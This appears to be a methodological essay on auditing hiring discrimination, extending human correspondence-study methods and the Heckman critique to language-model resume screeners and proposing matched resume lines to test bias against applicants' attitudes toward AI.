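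| Group and country | Original gap, in points | Corrected gap (standard error) | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, Belgium: callback | 8.2 | −4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Turkish, Belgium: immediate interview | 5.6 | −7.3 (8.7) | 0.55 |
| Middle Eastern, Sweden | 9.5 | 10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Gay men, Cyprus | 41.0 | 47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Lesbians, Cyprus | 41.1 | 49.9 (1.6) | 2.27 |
| Malay, Malaysia | 15.2 | −24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
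| Chinese, Canada | 5.3 | 13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Indian, Canada | 5.6 | 10.1 (4.1) | 1.26 |
| Chinese with an English first name, Canada | 6.3 | 2.9 (5.4) | 0.84 |
| Pakistani, Canada | 7.3 | 7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Greek, Canada | 3.5 | 16.9 (20.8) | 1.54 |
| British, Canada | 3.1 | −3.1 (4.5) | 0.75 |
| Black, United States | 3.0 | 7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |

All 13 estimates originally showed discrimination. After the correction, only six did, and one of those, for Black applicants in the United States, was significant only by a looser standard. Neumark and Rich conclude that the evidence for discrimination in hiring is less robust than it looks.

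That conclusion is fair, but counting only the six estimates that stayed significant exaggerates how much the correction undermines the original results. The seven failures include the Pakistani estimate, which hardly changed and lost significance only because its standard error grew from 0.9 points to 7.8. The Greek estimate became almost five times as large and far too imprecise to use. Only four of the 13 estimates changed sign. Two of those come from the same 736 applications in Belgium, and the Malaysian one depends on Chinese applicants varying nine times as much as Malay ones, which is hard to believe. The correction shows that some of the original gaps may be false, but not that most of them are.

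In the housing experiments, all seven estimates held up. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords care about little except whether a tenant can pay. An application shows this quite well, so applicants differ less in ways that matter to the landlord but can't be seen. Employers have to work with the person they hire, so they care about many more qualities that an application doesn't show.

A later test on age is also hard to interpret because the correction makes the estimates less precise. *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique* (Neumark, Burn and Button, 2016) compared male applicants aged 64 to 66 with others aged 29 to 31. For retail sales jobs, the correction reduced the estimated penalty for older men from 4.4 points to 0.5, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.9, so the data can't rule out a penalty of 4.4. For security jobs, the correction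 raised the estimated penalty from 2.8 points to 5.8.

### Do language models have the same problem?

A language model that answers yes or no also applies a threshold, as in the audit by Gao and colleagues, who switched off the randomness in the models' answers. Matching the resumes exactly doesn't remove the problem, because it comes from what a screener infers, not from what the resume contains.

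The meaning of "spread" is less obvious for a model. Neumark faces a similar problem with people, since employers who see identical resumes and hold the same beliefs should all make the same decision. He assumes that firms value unseen traits differently, or that each employer's guess contains a random error. A single model with its randomness switched off has neither source of variation, but its answers still vary with the job posting and the rest of the resume, and a signal could make them vary more. For example, a sceptical remark might count against an applicant for a software job and in favour of an applicant for an auditing job, which would widen the spread for sceptics without changing their average.

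The threshold also makes it hard to compare models by the size of their gaps. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had a larger gap in favour of Black names than GPT-3.5-turbo had in favour of White ones. But Llama gave different answers to the two resumes in 15% of pairs, against 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. When the answers differed, Llama favoured the Black name about 60% of the time, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White name 68% of the time. By that measure GPT-3.5-turbo had the stronger preference, but its gap was smaller because its answers differed less often.

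A callback gap can't appear if every resume is far above the shortlisting threshold. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine open-weight models resumes that met all of a job's mandatory criteria and 80–90% of the desirable ones, with added text that hinted at an ethnic background. Most of the models shortlisted everyone. A zero callback gap under those conditions is no evidence that a model would treat borderline applicants equally.

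Auditors of language models can avoid the threshold by asking for a score. The spread then no longer affects the average, as with the employer who gives marks. Chen and Xiao also asked for scores and found that those for minority applicants differed from those for Anglo applicants by less than 0.13 points out of 100. However, the models gave nearly everyone similar scores, which could hide a difference that matters near a cut-off.

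Another option is the log-probability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word before answering, so an auditor with access to these numbers can see whether "yes" was more likely for one version even if both got a yes. A score or log-probability avoids the problem only if it reflects how good the model expects the applicant to be. If it reflects how likely the applicant is to be good enough, it still depends on the threshold. In the worked example, such a model would give the sceptic with the weaker resume a 21% chance and the other applicant 16%, even though it applies no penalty.

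The most reliable remedy is to test each resume at many levels of quality, which an auditor can't do with a human recruiter. The auditor could vary the experience on each resume, for example from none to ten years, in both an AI-favourable and an AI-sceptical version, then compare how much experience each version needs to reach a 50% acceptance rate across many resumes. At that point the spread doesn't matter, because the formula gives 50% whenever shown quality minus the penalty equals the threshold. With a penalty of 0.25, sceptics reach 50% only when their shown quality is 0.25 above the threshold, whatever their spread. This method still assumes that a year of experience counts equally in both versions, but the distribution only has to be symmetric, not a bell curve.

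The critique's point about averages still holds. If sceptics need an extra year of experience to get a yes, the model may be penalising their opinion or inferring from it that they are less skilled, and testing more levels of experience won't show which. Neumark and Rich could set this question aside because both are illegal when the attribute is race. The distinction matters more for attitudes toward AI, since an inference about skill might be correct and relevant to the job.

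Researchers usually try to separate a penalty from a guess (statistical discrimination) by adding information and checking whether the gap shrinks. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this with ten language models, which scored resumes labelled male, female or neither. Seven of the ten were biased against men in at least one industry. In eight of the ten, the bias stayed the same however much of the resume the model saw, and the paper concludes that it was not statistical. The paper also reports no "spread bias", meaning that results for men and women varied equally, but the Heckman–Siegelman critique concerns a different spread, that of unseen productivity.

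A callback gap that stays constant as resumes get longer is weaker evidence of discrimination if the added text doesn't address the trait the model is inferring. For example, ten years of detailed bookkeeping experience would not show whether an AI sceptic can use the firm's AI tools.

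## Can an attitude be put on a resume without changing anything else?

An auditor can come close to adding an attitude to a resume without changing anything else, but can't do it completely. Swapping one name for another leaves every stated qualification unchanged, which let Gao and colleagues also compare men with women, in 48,048 pairs per model. A name may suggest things such as social class, but it isn't a claim about the applicant's work. An opinion about AI is part of the application's content, so an employer who reads that an applicant thinks AI does more harm than good learns something about her judgement, and may wonder what she will do when the firm buys an AI tool.

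An auditor can give the comparison applicant a line that matches in everything except the attitude, and add further versions to find out which inferences the screener is making. Deleting the words that prompt these inferences would also remove the attitude.

### How earlier audits signalled beliefs

Researchers who study human employers have faced the same difficulty with sexual orientation, politics, religion and union membership. They usually gave the applicant an affiliation, and in the better designs, the comparison applicant had a similar one.

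Tilcsik (2011), in *Pride and Prejudice*, answered 1,769 US job advertisements with two resumes each. One applicant had been treasurer of a gay student group and the other treasurer of a left-wing student group, roles that require the same skill. Employers might assume that a gay activist is left-wing, so Tilcsik used a left-wing group as the control to make them assume it of both applicants. The gay applicant got a callback 7.2% of the time and the control applicant 11.5%. If some employers dislike socialists, this gap understates the penalty the gay applicant would face compared with someone from a politically neutral club. The design also cannot separate the effect of being gay from the effect of choosing to mention it to an employer.

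Kline and colleagues also compared applicants who listed club memberships with applicants who did not. Neither political clubs nor LGBTQ clubs had a significant effect on employer contact. The estimate for LGBTQ clubs was less precise than those for race, sex and age, so the study could have missed a small penalty, but it would probably have detected one as large as Tilcsik found. Recruiters may also skip the list of activities and miss the club. Opposite reactions from employers on the left and right may have cancelled out in the average.

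Partisan campaign work on a resume reveals a political attitude, but it also suggests organising ability, and perhaps poor judgement about what belongs on a resume. To address this, Gift and Gift (2015), in *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, sent 1,200 resumes to employers in one strongly conservative US county and one strongly liberal one. Some applicants had done campaign work for a party, while the control applicants had no party affiliation. Supporters of the locally unpopular party got fewer callbacks than the control applicants, and supporters of the locally popular party did not get significantly more. Campaign work suggests the same ability or poor judgement whichever party it is for, so these traits can't easily explain why only one party's supporters lost callbacks, unless local sympathy offset the loss for the other party's supporters. An audit of language models could similarly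 vary the employer in the prompt, for example from an AI company to a trade union that campaigns against automation.

In *Religious affiliation and hiring discrimination in New England*, Wright, Wallace and colleagues (2013) sent 6,400 resumes to 1,600 job postings. The applicants were atheist, Catholic, evangelical, Jewish, Muslim, pagan or "Wallonian", and a control group gave no religion. The researchers made up the Wallonian religion as a placebo, a signal that should have no effect if their explanation is right. Resumes with any affiliation got about a quarter fewer phone calls than the control group, and Muslim applicants got a third fewer responses of any kind.

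The Wallonian religion is invented, so no employer can have a grudge against its followers. If they lose callbacks, the cause must be something more general, such as unfamiliarity or a feeling that religion has no place on a resume. When members of the same team repeated the experiment in the American South, Wallonians faced a moderate penalty, evangelical Christians faced little, and Jewish applicants faced none that the researchers detected. So part of the penalty for the less familiar religions may have nothing to do with what their followers believe.

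Disclosing an attitude can also change how an employer expects the applicant to behave. Baert and Omey (2015), in *Hiring Discrimination Against Pro-union Applicants*, sent Belgian employers matched applications, some of which disclosed union membership, and found that the union members were at a disadvantage. An employer might not object to a union member's opinions or doubt her ability, but still expect her to push for higher pay. Similarly, an employer may think a critic of AI is able to use the company's software but worry that she will refuse to.

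### Which attitude should the line express?

"Pro-AI" and "anti-AI" are too vague to turn into a resume line. Sindermann, Sha and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence*, developed a five-item questionnaire and tested it in German, Chinese and English. The answers formed two dimensions. "Acceptance" covered trusting AI and expecting it to benefit humankind, while "fear" covered being afraid of AI and expecting it to destroy humankind and cause many job losses. People who scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other, but because the dimensions are separate, someone can both trust AI and fear it. Schepman and Rodway (2020), who developed the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, also found that positive and negative attitudes needed separate scores.

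These questionnaires support a distinction between acceptance and fear, but they don't establish that trust and enthusiasm are separate, and none of the five items is about oversight. A resume line can still express any one of the four attitudes without the others, and an employer might react differently to each.

| Attitude | Possible resume line |
|---|---|
| Trust | "I trust the answers that AI tools give me." |
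| Enthusiasm | "I enjoy trying out new AI tools." |
| Fear | "I worry about what AI will do to office jobs." |
| Wish for oversight | "I think a person should check AI's work before anyone relies on it." |

Someone who enjoys trying out AI tools has presumably used a few, so the enthusiastic line also suggests skill. The line about trust might count against an accountant, whose job is to check figures. Many employers would regard the line about oversight as ordinary good practice, and either a keen user of AI or a critic could write it. If an auditor grouped fear and oversight into one "sceptical" category, a reward for oversight could offset a penalty for fear and hide it. Mao and colleagues sorted attitudes toward AI into four stances.

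Stating a general judgement about whether AI does good or harm avoids some of these problems. Such a judgement is close to the acceptance dimension and doesn't indicate whether the applicant has used AI or how she would work with it. The audit's result then applies only to that judgement, and testing fear of AI or views on oversight would require another set of resume lines.

### Where on the application should it go?

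An applicant can express an opinion in a sentence, argue for it in a letter, or imply it through a club or a campaign.

| Place | Favourable version | Critical version | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary at the top of the resume | "I think AI does more good than harm in office work." | "I think AI does more harm than good in office work." | Judgement about what belongs on a resume |
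| Cover letter | A paragraph on why she welcomes AI | A paragraph on why she does not | Reasoning, writing ability, knowledge of AI |
| Club | "Treasurer, AI Enthusiasts' Club" | "Treasurer, AI Sceptics' Club" | Sociability, and practice with AI in the first club |
| Volunteering | "Volunteer, campaign for faster AI development" | "Volunteer, campaign to pause AI development" | Politics, organising ability, strength of conviction |

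The sentence in the summary is the easiest to match, because the two versions can be almost identical. But few people put an opinion about technology at the top of a resume, so both versions are odd, though perhaps not equally. Praise for AI could pass as ordinary self-promotion, while criticism may look like a misplaced complaint. The comparison can therefore still pick up a reaction to the applicant's judgement about what belongs on a resume.

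An opinion about AI looks more natural in a cover letter than on a resume, but it comes with reasons. A good argument against AI mentions particular failures, so it may show more knowledge than a general statement in favour of AI. An auditor would have to match the two arguments for quality and detail as well as tone. Some screeners also never receive the letter.

Clubs are a normal resume entry, and the auditor can copy Tilcsik by making both applicants treasurer. But members of an AI enthusiasts' club probably use AI in their spare time, so club membership mixes attitude with skill more than a plain sentence about attitude does. Volunteering for a campaign is the strongest signal of conviction, but it is the least specific to attitudes toward AI, because a screener might respond to activism of any kind or take support for a pause on AI as a sign of the applicant's politics. The comparison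 applicant would need to do the same work for a campaign that has similar politics but is unrelated to AI.

The name on a resume can also affect how people interpret a mention of AI. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which people reviewed the same AI-assisted CV under the names Emily and James. Emily's was twice as likely to raise doubts about her competence. One reviewer wrote that she "can't even write a CV herself", while another thought James "just needed a bit of help putting it together". The reviewers were reacting to the use of AI, not an opinion about it, and a language model may not share their reaction. Still, the result is a good reason to use the same names on the favourable and critical versions and to check the results for men and women separately. Leaving the name out wouldn't fully solve the problem, because enthusiasm for AI may itself suggest that the applicant is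 a man. The same article cites an estimate by Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School that the gap between men and women in AI adoption is about 25%.

### Stating an attribute and implying it can give different results

A resume can state an attitude outright, as an opinion in the summary, or only imply it, by listing a club. *Automating inequality?*, a study of gender published in PNAS on 16 November 2026, suggests that this choice can affect what an audit finds. The study came out of a project at Bocconi University in Milan. The plan, registered as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), was for language models to write and then screen CVs in three conditions: the researchers would tell the model that the job seeker was a woman, tell it that the job seeker was a man, or leave gender out.

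*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), in Russian, is the fullest account of the published experiment. Six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations, or 60 per model for each occupation. Models then rated the candidates and recommended salaries. When the researchers stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially large pay gap, the difference reached about $186.

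The researchers then signalled gender with a male or female name instead of stating it. In occupations with a large pay gap, five of the six models still recommended less for women, but GPT 5.4 tended to do the opposite. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) also notes that names did not always produce the same pattern as stated gender. For at least one model, how gender is signalled seems to affect the direction of the result as well as its size.

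One possible reason is that names carry hints about age, race and class that a plain statement of gender does not. Another is that a stated gender is more obvious than one implied by a name, and may trigger whatever the model learned in training about avoiding discrimination. The accounts of the study don't establish which explanation is right. The comparison also concerns recommended pay, so it may not apply to screening decisions.

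In an experiment by the Manhattan Institute (2026), most models picked women slightly more often than men when choosing between candidates for promotions, university places or loans. Removing the field that stated each candidate's gender reduced the preference but did not end it, probably because the names remained. Likewise, a sentence in the resume's summary that states an attitude toward AI might have a larger effect than a club membership that implies it. Finding an effect in the same direction with both is better evidence that the attitude itself matters than testing only one of them many times.

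The Bocconi study also shows why a language model shouldn't write the two versions from scratch. The models stressed friendliness and a readiness to help colleagues more often in women's resumes. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a program they had trained correctly guessed the gender from the remaining text 81% of the time. Changing only the stated gender on a finished resume also changed its score, so the wording and the label each had an effect. Similarly, a model asked for "an AI sceptic's resume" could change the career and personality as well as the opinion. Inserting the opinion by hand into one finished resume is safer.

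More detail about education and experience made the men's and women's resumes more alike, but the scores were still biased. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed little. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to an expert quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026).

The effect of gender depended on the job. In occupations where at most a tenth of workers are women, women scored about 2.7% lower than men and were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening in a simulated selection. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, the gap in scores was about the same size but favoured women. The average gap in scores was close to zero. However, in a December 2024 abstract from an earlier round of the project, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that models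 discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated occupations. The abstract doesn't name the models, so it is hard to know whether newer models or other changes account for the difference.

Attitudes toward AI could easily follow a similar pattern, so the resume lines that express them should make sense in many occupations, and the auditor should report results separately for each occupational group.

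### A set of matched lines

An auditor can separate attitude from skill by varying both at once. For *A Field Experiment on the Hiring Gap in AI Skills and Gender*, Li, Ma and Xu (2024) registered a plan to send thousands of fictitious resumes to employers in China, randomly varying the applicants' AI skills and gender. That design can show how much employers value AI skill. Adding an opinion about AI to each resume would show how employers respond to the attitude when they already know the applicant's skill.

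Two sentences are enough for the office coordinator at the freight company. The first describes something she did, with or without AI, and the second gives her opinion of AI.

| Attitude | AI skill stated | AI skill absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "I set up the AI tool that sorts our invoices. I think AI does more good than harm in office work." | "I set up the spreadsheet that sorts our invoices. I think AI does more good than harm in office work." |
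| Neutral | "I set up the AI tool that sorts our invoices. I think AI does as much good as harm in office work." | "I set up the spreadsheet that sorts our invoices. I think AI does as much good as harm in office work." |
| Critical | "I set up the AI tool that sorts our invoices. I think AI does more harm than good in office work." | "I set up the spreadsheet that sorts our invoices. I think AI does more harm than good in office work." |

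The positive and critical opinions contain exactly the same words in a different order, so a screener that only looked for keywords would treat them alike. The applicant without AI skill solved the same problem with a spreadsheet, so she does not look idle.

The remaining difference is that "more harm than good" is a much more familiar phrase than "more good than harm", and a language model might respond to that. A second pair, such as "I am glad that AI is coming to office work" and "I am sorry that AI is coming to office work", avoids this problem. If only the first pair produces a gap, the phrase's familiarity is a likely cause.

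Two placebos replace the opinion about AI and leave everything else as it was:

| Placebo | Positive version | Critical version |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on another technology | "I think video calls do more good than harm in office work." | "I think video calls do more harm than good in office work." |
| Caution about something other than AI | "I think quick decisions do more good than harm in office work." | "I think quick decisions do more harm than good in office work." |

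The line about video calls tests whether the screener marks down anyone who criticises workplace technology. The line about quick decisions tests whether it reacts to caution in general, because a critic of AI may seem hesitant. Both placebos also put an unrequested opinion at the top of the resume, so they share much of the oddness of the AI lines.

### What the comparisons isolate

Suppose the screener gives the resumes these average marks out of 100. The numbers are invented.

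| Opinion | AI skill stated | AI skill absent |
|---|---|---|
| AI: positive | 78 | 72 |
| AI: neutral | 77 | 70 |
| AI: critical | 75 | 64 |
| Video calls: positive | 78 | 71 |
| Video calls: critical | 76 | 69 |
| Quick decisions: positive | 77 | 70 |
| Quick decisions: critical | 76 | 69 |

The critic of AI scores 8 points lower than the enthusiast when the resume shows no AI skill, but only 3 points lower when it does. This 5-point reduction is what one would expect if the screener had been treating criticism of AI as a sign of lower skill. The effect of the skill itself is easiest to measure on resumes with a neutral opinion, where those listing the AI tool score 7 points higher than those listing the spreadsheet.

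The neutral lines also show where the 8-point difference comes from. Without AI skill, enthusiasm adds 2 points and criticism subtracts 6, so this screener penalises critics more than it rewards enthusiasts. An audit with only enthusiastic and critical versions could not separate the penalty from the reward. The neutral lines still express a balanced opinion about AI. A further version with no opinion would measure the effect of raising the subject, much as the control group in the religion experiments measured the penalty for mentioning religion.

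The placebos show how much of the penalty is specific to AI. Criticising video calls carries a 2-point penalty in both columns. Subtracting it leaves about 6 of the 8 points specific to AI when the resume states no AI skill, and only 1 of the 3 when it does. Caution about quick decisions carries a 1-point penalty, but the auditor shouldn't subtract this as well, because a person who criticises video calls may also sound cautious, so the 2 points may already include it.

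Even the last point would not prove taste-based discrimination. The applicant has shown that she can set up an AI tool, but she might still refuse to use the next one, just as a skilled union member might go on strike. Her resume may also seem inconsistent, since she built something that she believes does harm. To test the first explanation, the auditor could add "I use whatever tools the job requires" to every version. If the remaining gap closes, it was probably due to the risk of refusal. To test the second, the auditor could give the applicant a skill that is consistent with either opinion, such as finding errors in AI systems.

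### Checking the lines with blind raters

Whoever wrote the lines knows what each is meant to convey, and is therefore a poor judge of whether they match. People who don't know the purpose of the study should rate the lines before they go to any screener. Each rater should see only one version, because someone who reads "more good than harm" and then "more harm than good" will guess what the study is about and may exaggerate the difference.

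Raters need to answer questions about what the line states and about what they infer from it. On what it states, they might rate the applicant's opinion of AI from −3 (very critical) to +3 (very favourable), say how strongly she holds it, and note whether the line gives any evidence that she can use AI. If raters put the positive line at +2 and the critical one at −3, the opinions are unequal in strength and the auditor should rewrite one. The auditor should also write video-call lines that raters judge to be as strong as the AI lines. This is hard because people tend to care more about AI than about video calls, and the same words may seem more heated when the subject is AI.

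For the second kind, raters could estimate the applicant's politics, sociability, skill with AI, and judgement about what to put on a resume. Differences in these estimates need more care because they don't always mean the wording is at fault. If raters think the critic less skilled although both lines give the same evidence of skill, they may be making the very inference that the audit is meant to detect. Rewriting the critical line until its author seems just as skilled would hide that inference, so the auditor should record the difference and use the versions with stated skill to address it. A line that makes raters think of a political party may be worth rewording, however, because different wording might express the same opinion without the politics.

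*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), a study of how names affect language models' job and salary recommendations, used GPT-4o to replace names and gendered pronouns in 560 biographies, then checked all of them manually for gender-neutrality. The Bocconi result suggests that reading alone may not be enough, since a program could still predict gender correctly four times out of five from resumes that never directly mentioned it. An auditor who uses cover letters could run the same test on attitude by removing the sentences about AI and training a program to predict from the rest whether the writer was a critic or an enthusiast. If the program does clearly better than chance, the letters differ in more than their sentences about AI.

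Raters can confirm that people understand a line as intended, but the language model being audited may interpret it differently. The auditor can also give the model the raters' questions, in requests separate from the screening. If people see a mild reservation but the model's answers indicate outright hostility, the line is a stronger signal to the model than the auditor intended. Agreement between the raters and the model is less informative, because the model's answer to a direct question about an applicant may not match what affects her score during screening.

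## How is the audit run on a language model?

Gao and colleagues' audit of racial bias is worth following in detail because it closely copies a field experiment on human employers and reports its raw counts. An audit of attitudes toward AI could use the same procedure, but vary an opinion about AI instead of a name.

### From job posting to answer

Gao and colleagues took real US job postings from a mix of large companies that matched the one in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. They kept entry-level jobs by searching the titles for words such as "analyst" and "coordinator", which left 6,006 postings after they removed incomplete records. For each posting they then did the following:

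1. Build four candidate profiles, each with a school, a degree, grades and earlier jobs that suit the area and industry.
2. Make two copies of each profile, and give one a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name, both drawn at random.
3. Send each copy to the model on its own, with the same instructions every time.
4. Record the "yes" or "no", and discard any answer that contains neither word.

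Four pairs for each of 6,006 postings make 24,024 pairs, or 48,048 requests per model.

The researchers set the temperature to zero to remove randomness from the models' answers. At this setting, a model always picks the word it rates most probable. Identical requests still sometimes get different answers, so Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, repeated some prompts unchanged to see how much the answers varied. This random variation affects both versions about equally, so it makes a gap between them harder to detect but doesn't create one.

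Some of the models can reason at length before they answer. Gao and colleagues switched this off, so their results may not apply to an employer who leaves it on.

### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396 (the discordant pairs), it accepted only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times.

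callback gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses, the expected number of heads is 698, and the actual number is usually within about 40 of that. Here it was 953. McNemar's test, the standard test for matched yes-or-no data, measures how lopsided the split is:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

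Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 is almost certainly not due to chance. The test ignores pairs that got the same answer, because they don't show which name the model favours.

McNemar's test also treats every pair as independent, although each posting supplied four of them. If something about a posting, such as the firm or the city, made the model favour the White name in all four pairs, the auditor would learn little more from those four than from one. In the worst case, the 24,024 pairs would carry only as much information as 6,006, and the standard error would double from 0.15 points to 0.31. The gap would still be almost seven times the larger standard error.

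Gao and colleagues dealt with this by clustering, treating all the pairs from one posting as a unit. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap from all the pairs from those postings. They did this 2,000 times, and 95% of the results fell between 1.82 and 2.43 points. The formula for independent pairs gives the same range to two decimal places, so clustering made no practical difference in this audit.

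If an auditor added the same two sentences about AI to 10,000 resumes, any quirk in their wording would affect every pair of resumes, and adding more resumes would not average it out. The auditor therefore needs many different sentences, and should cluster the results by sentence as well as by posting.

### Results for fourteen models

In the table, a positive gap favours White names and a negative one favours Black names.

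| Model (developer) | Released | Accepted | Only White name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Gap in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | Mar 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | Jul 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
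| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | Nov 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (Google) | Jun 2025 | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) |
| GPT-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Aug 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | Oct 2025 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) |
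| Grok-4.1-fast (xAI) | Nov 2025 | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | Feb 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | Mar 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | Mar 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | Apr 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |

Nine of the thirteen later models favour Black names at the usual 5% significance level, and none favours White names. However, fourteen separate tests at that level have about an even chance of producing at least one false positive, even if no model is biased. Gao and colleagues therefore also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. After the correction, the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant, which leaves seven models that significantly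 favour Black names.

The results for gender are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve later models with complete data, ten favoured women and two showed no detectable gap. The largest gap in favour of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first pushed them from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality as the methods improved. The evidence is thin. Evidence for the first stage comes from a single 2023 model, and evidence for the last comes mostly from GPT-5.4-mini. But GLM-5.1, released a month after GPT-5.4-mini, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

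### Why earlier audits found different biases

GPT-3.5's results in other audits are also hard to explain by the model's age. In the correspondence audit of teaching applications by Gaebler and colleagues, eight models, including GPT-3.5, rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5's disparities were about average in size and in the opposite direction to the one Gao and colleagues found.

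VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes a third audit, which found a different pattern. An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 made-up resumes from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave its highest scores to Black women and its lowest to Black men. It scored women 0.45 points higher than men on average, although a model of the same name favoured men in the yes-or-no audit.

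The researchers may have used different releases of GPT-3.5, and their tasks differed a great deal. Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on a short profile, whereas Gaebler and colleagues asked for a written summary and marks based on a full resume and interview transcript. Both results could be correct, since a model may favour one group in one task and another group in a different task. An audit of AI attitudes should therefore use a task close to the one an employer would set.

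Gaebler and colleagues also checked whether the models could detect the altered details, by asking them to identify each candidate's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended race and gender over 90% of the time. The exceptions were mainly weaker models that refused to answer or wrote nonsense.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) audited a different kind of program, the embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers added names to 554 resumes and put them through three such models, along with 571 job descriptions. They then calculated how similar each resume was to each job description and selected the top 10%. This method ranks resumes much as a search engine ranks pages for a query, without the model producing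 a written assessment of the candidate.

Resumes with White names were selected significantly more often in 85.1% of the tests, and those with Black names in 8.6%. These names reflected the US population, so the White ones were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black ones. When the researchers used White names that were only as common as the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the apparent racial preference may therefore have been a preference for familiar names. A familiar phrase such as "more harm than good" could distort an audit of AI attitudes in the same way.

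The 85.1% figure is the share of tests that found a preference, but it is also easy to misread as the size of that preference. In the original study, Black men's names did better than White men's names in 0% of tests. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, even wrote that Black men's names were "selected 0% of the time" compared with White men's names.

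Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed the same data to measure the size of the difference. When one of the models picked its top 50 from resumes with White and Black men's names, the selection rate of the group chosen less often was, on average, 76% of the other group's. But that ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher one, so chance also pushes it below 100%. In fifty tosses of a fair coin, the side that came up less often would appear, on average, about 81% as often as the other. The preference for White men's names was consistent across the tests, but it may have been modest in a typical selection.

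A single model can appear to favour different groups depending on what it is asked to produce. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries, suggest jobs and write recommendations for 2,484 resumes, each in twelve versions. GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions, but in the audit by Gao and colleagues it accepted women more often than men, by 1.85 points. The comparison isn't exact, since Keita and colleagues also gave men and women different descriptions, such as "technical" and "understanding". But when they made the descriptions identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of the four models they tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter.

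### What changes when the employer is a model

A model can judge both versions of a resume separately, so an auditor sees both decisions and doesn't have to estimate one of them from similar applicants. The audit also wastes nobody's time. Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 fictitious applications to real employers, but no recruiter had to read the resumes that Gao and colleagues created.

It also costs little to repeat the test many times. The fourteen models gave about 670,000 answers in the race audit alone, eight times the number of applications in that field experiment. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) argue that audits built by hand are too slow and expensive to repeat every time a company retrains its screening software, and they propose automating them fully. The low cost of repetition makes it practical for an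 audit of attitudes to test dozens of sentences on resumes of many levels of quality.

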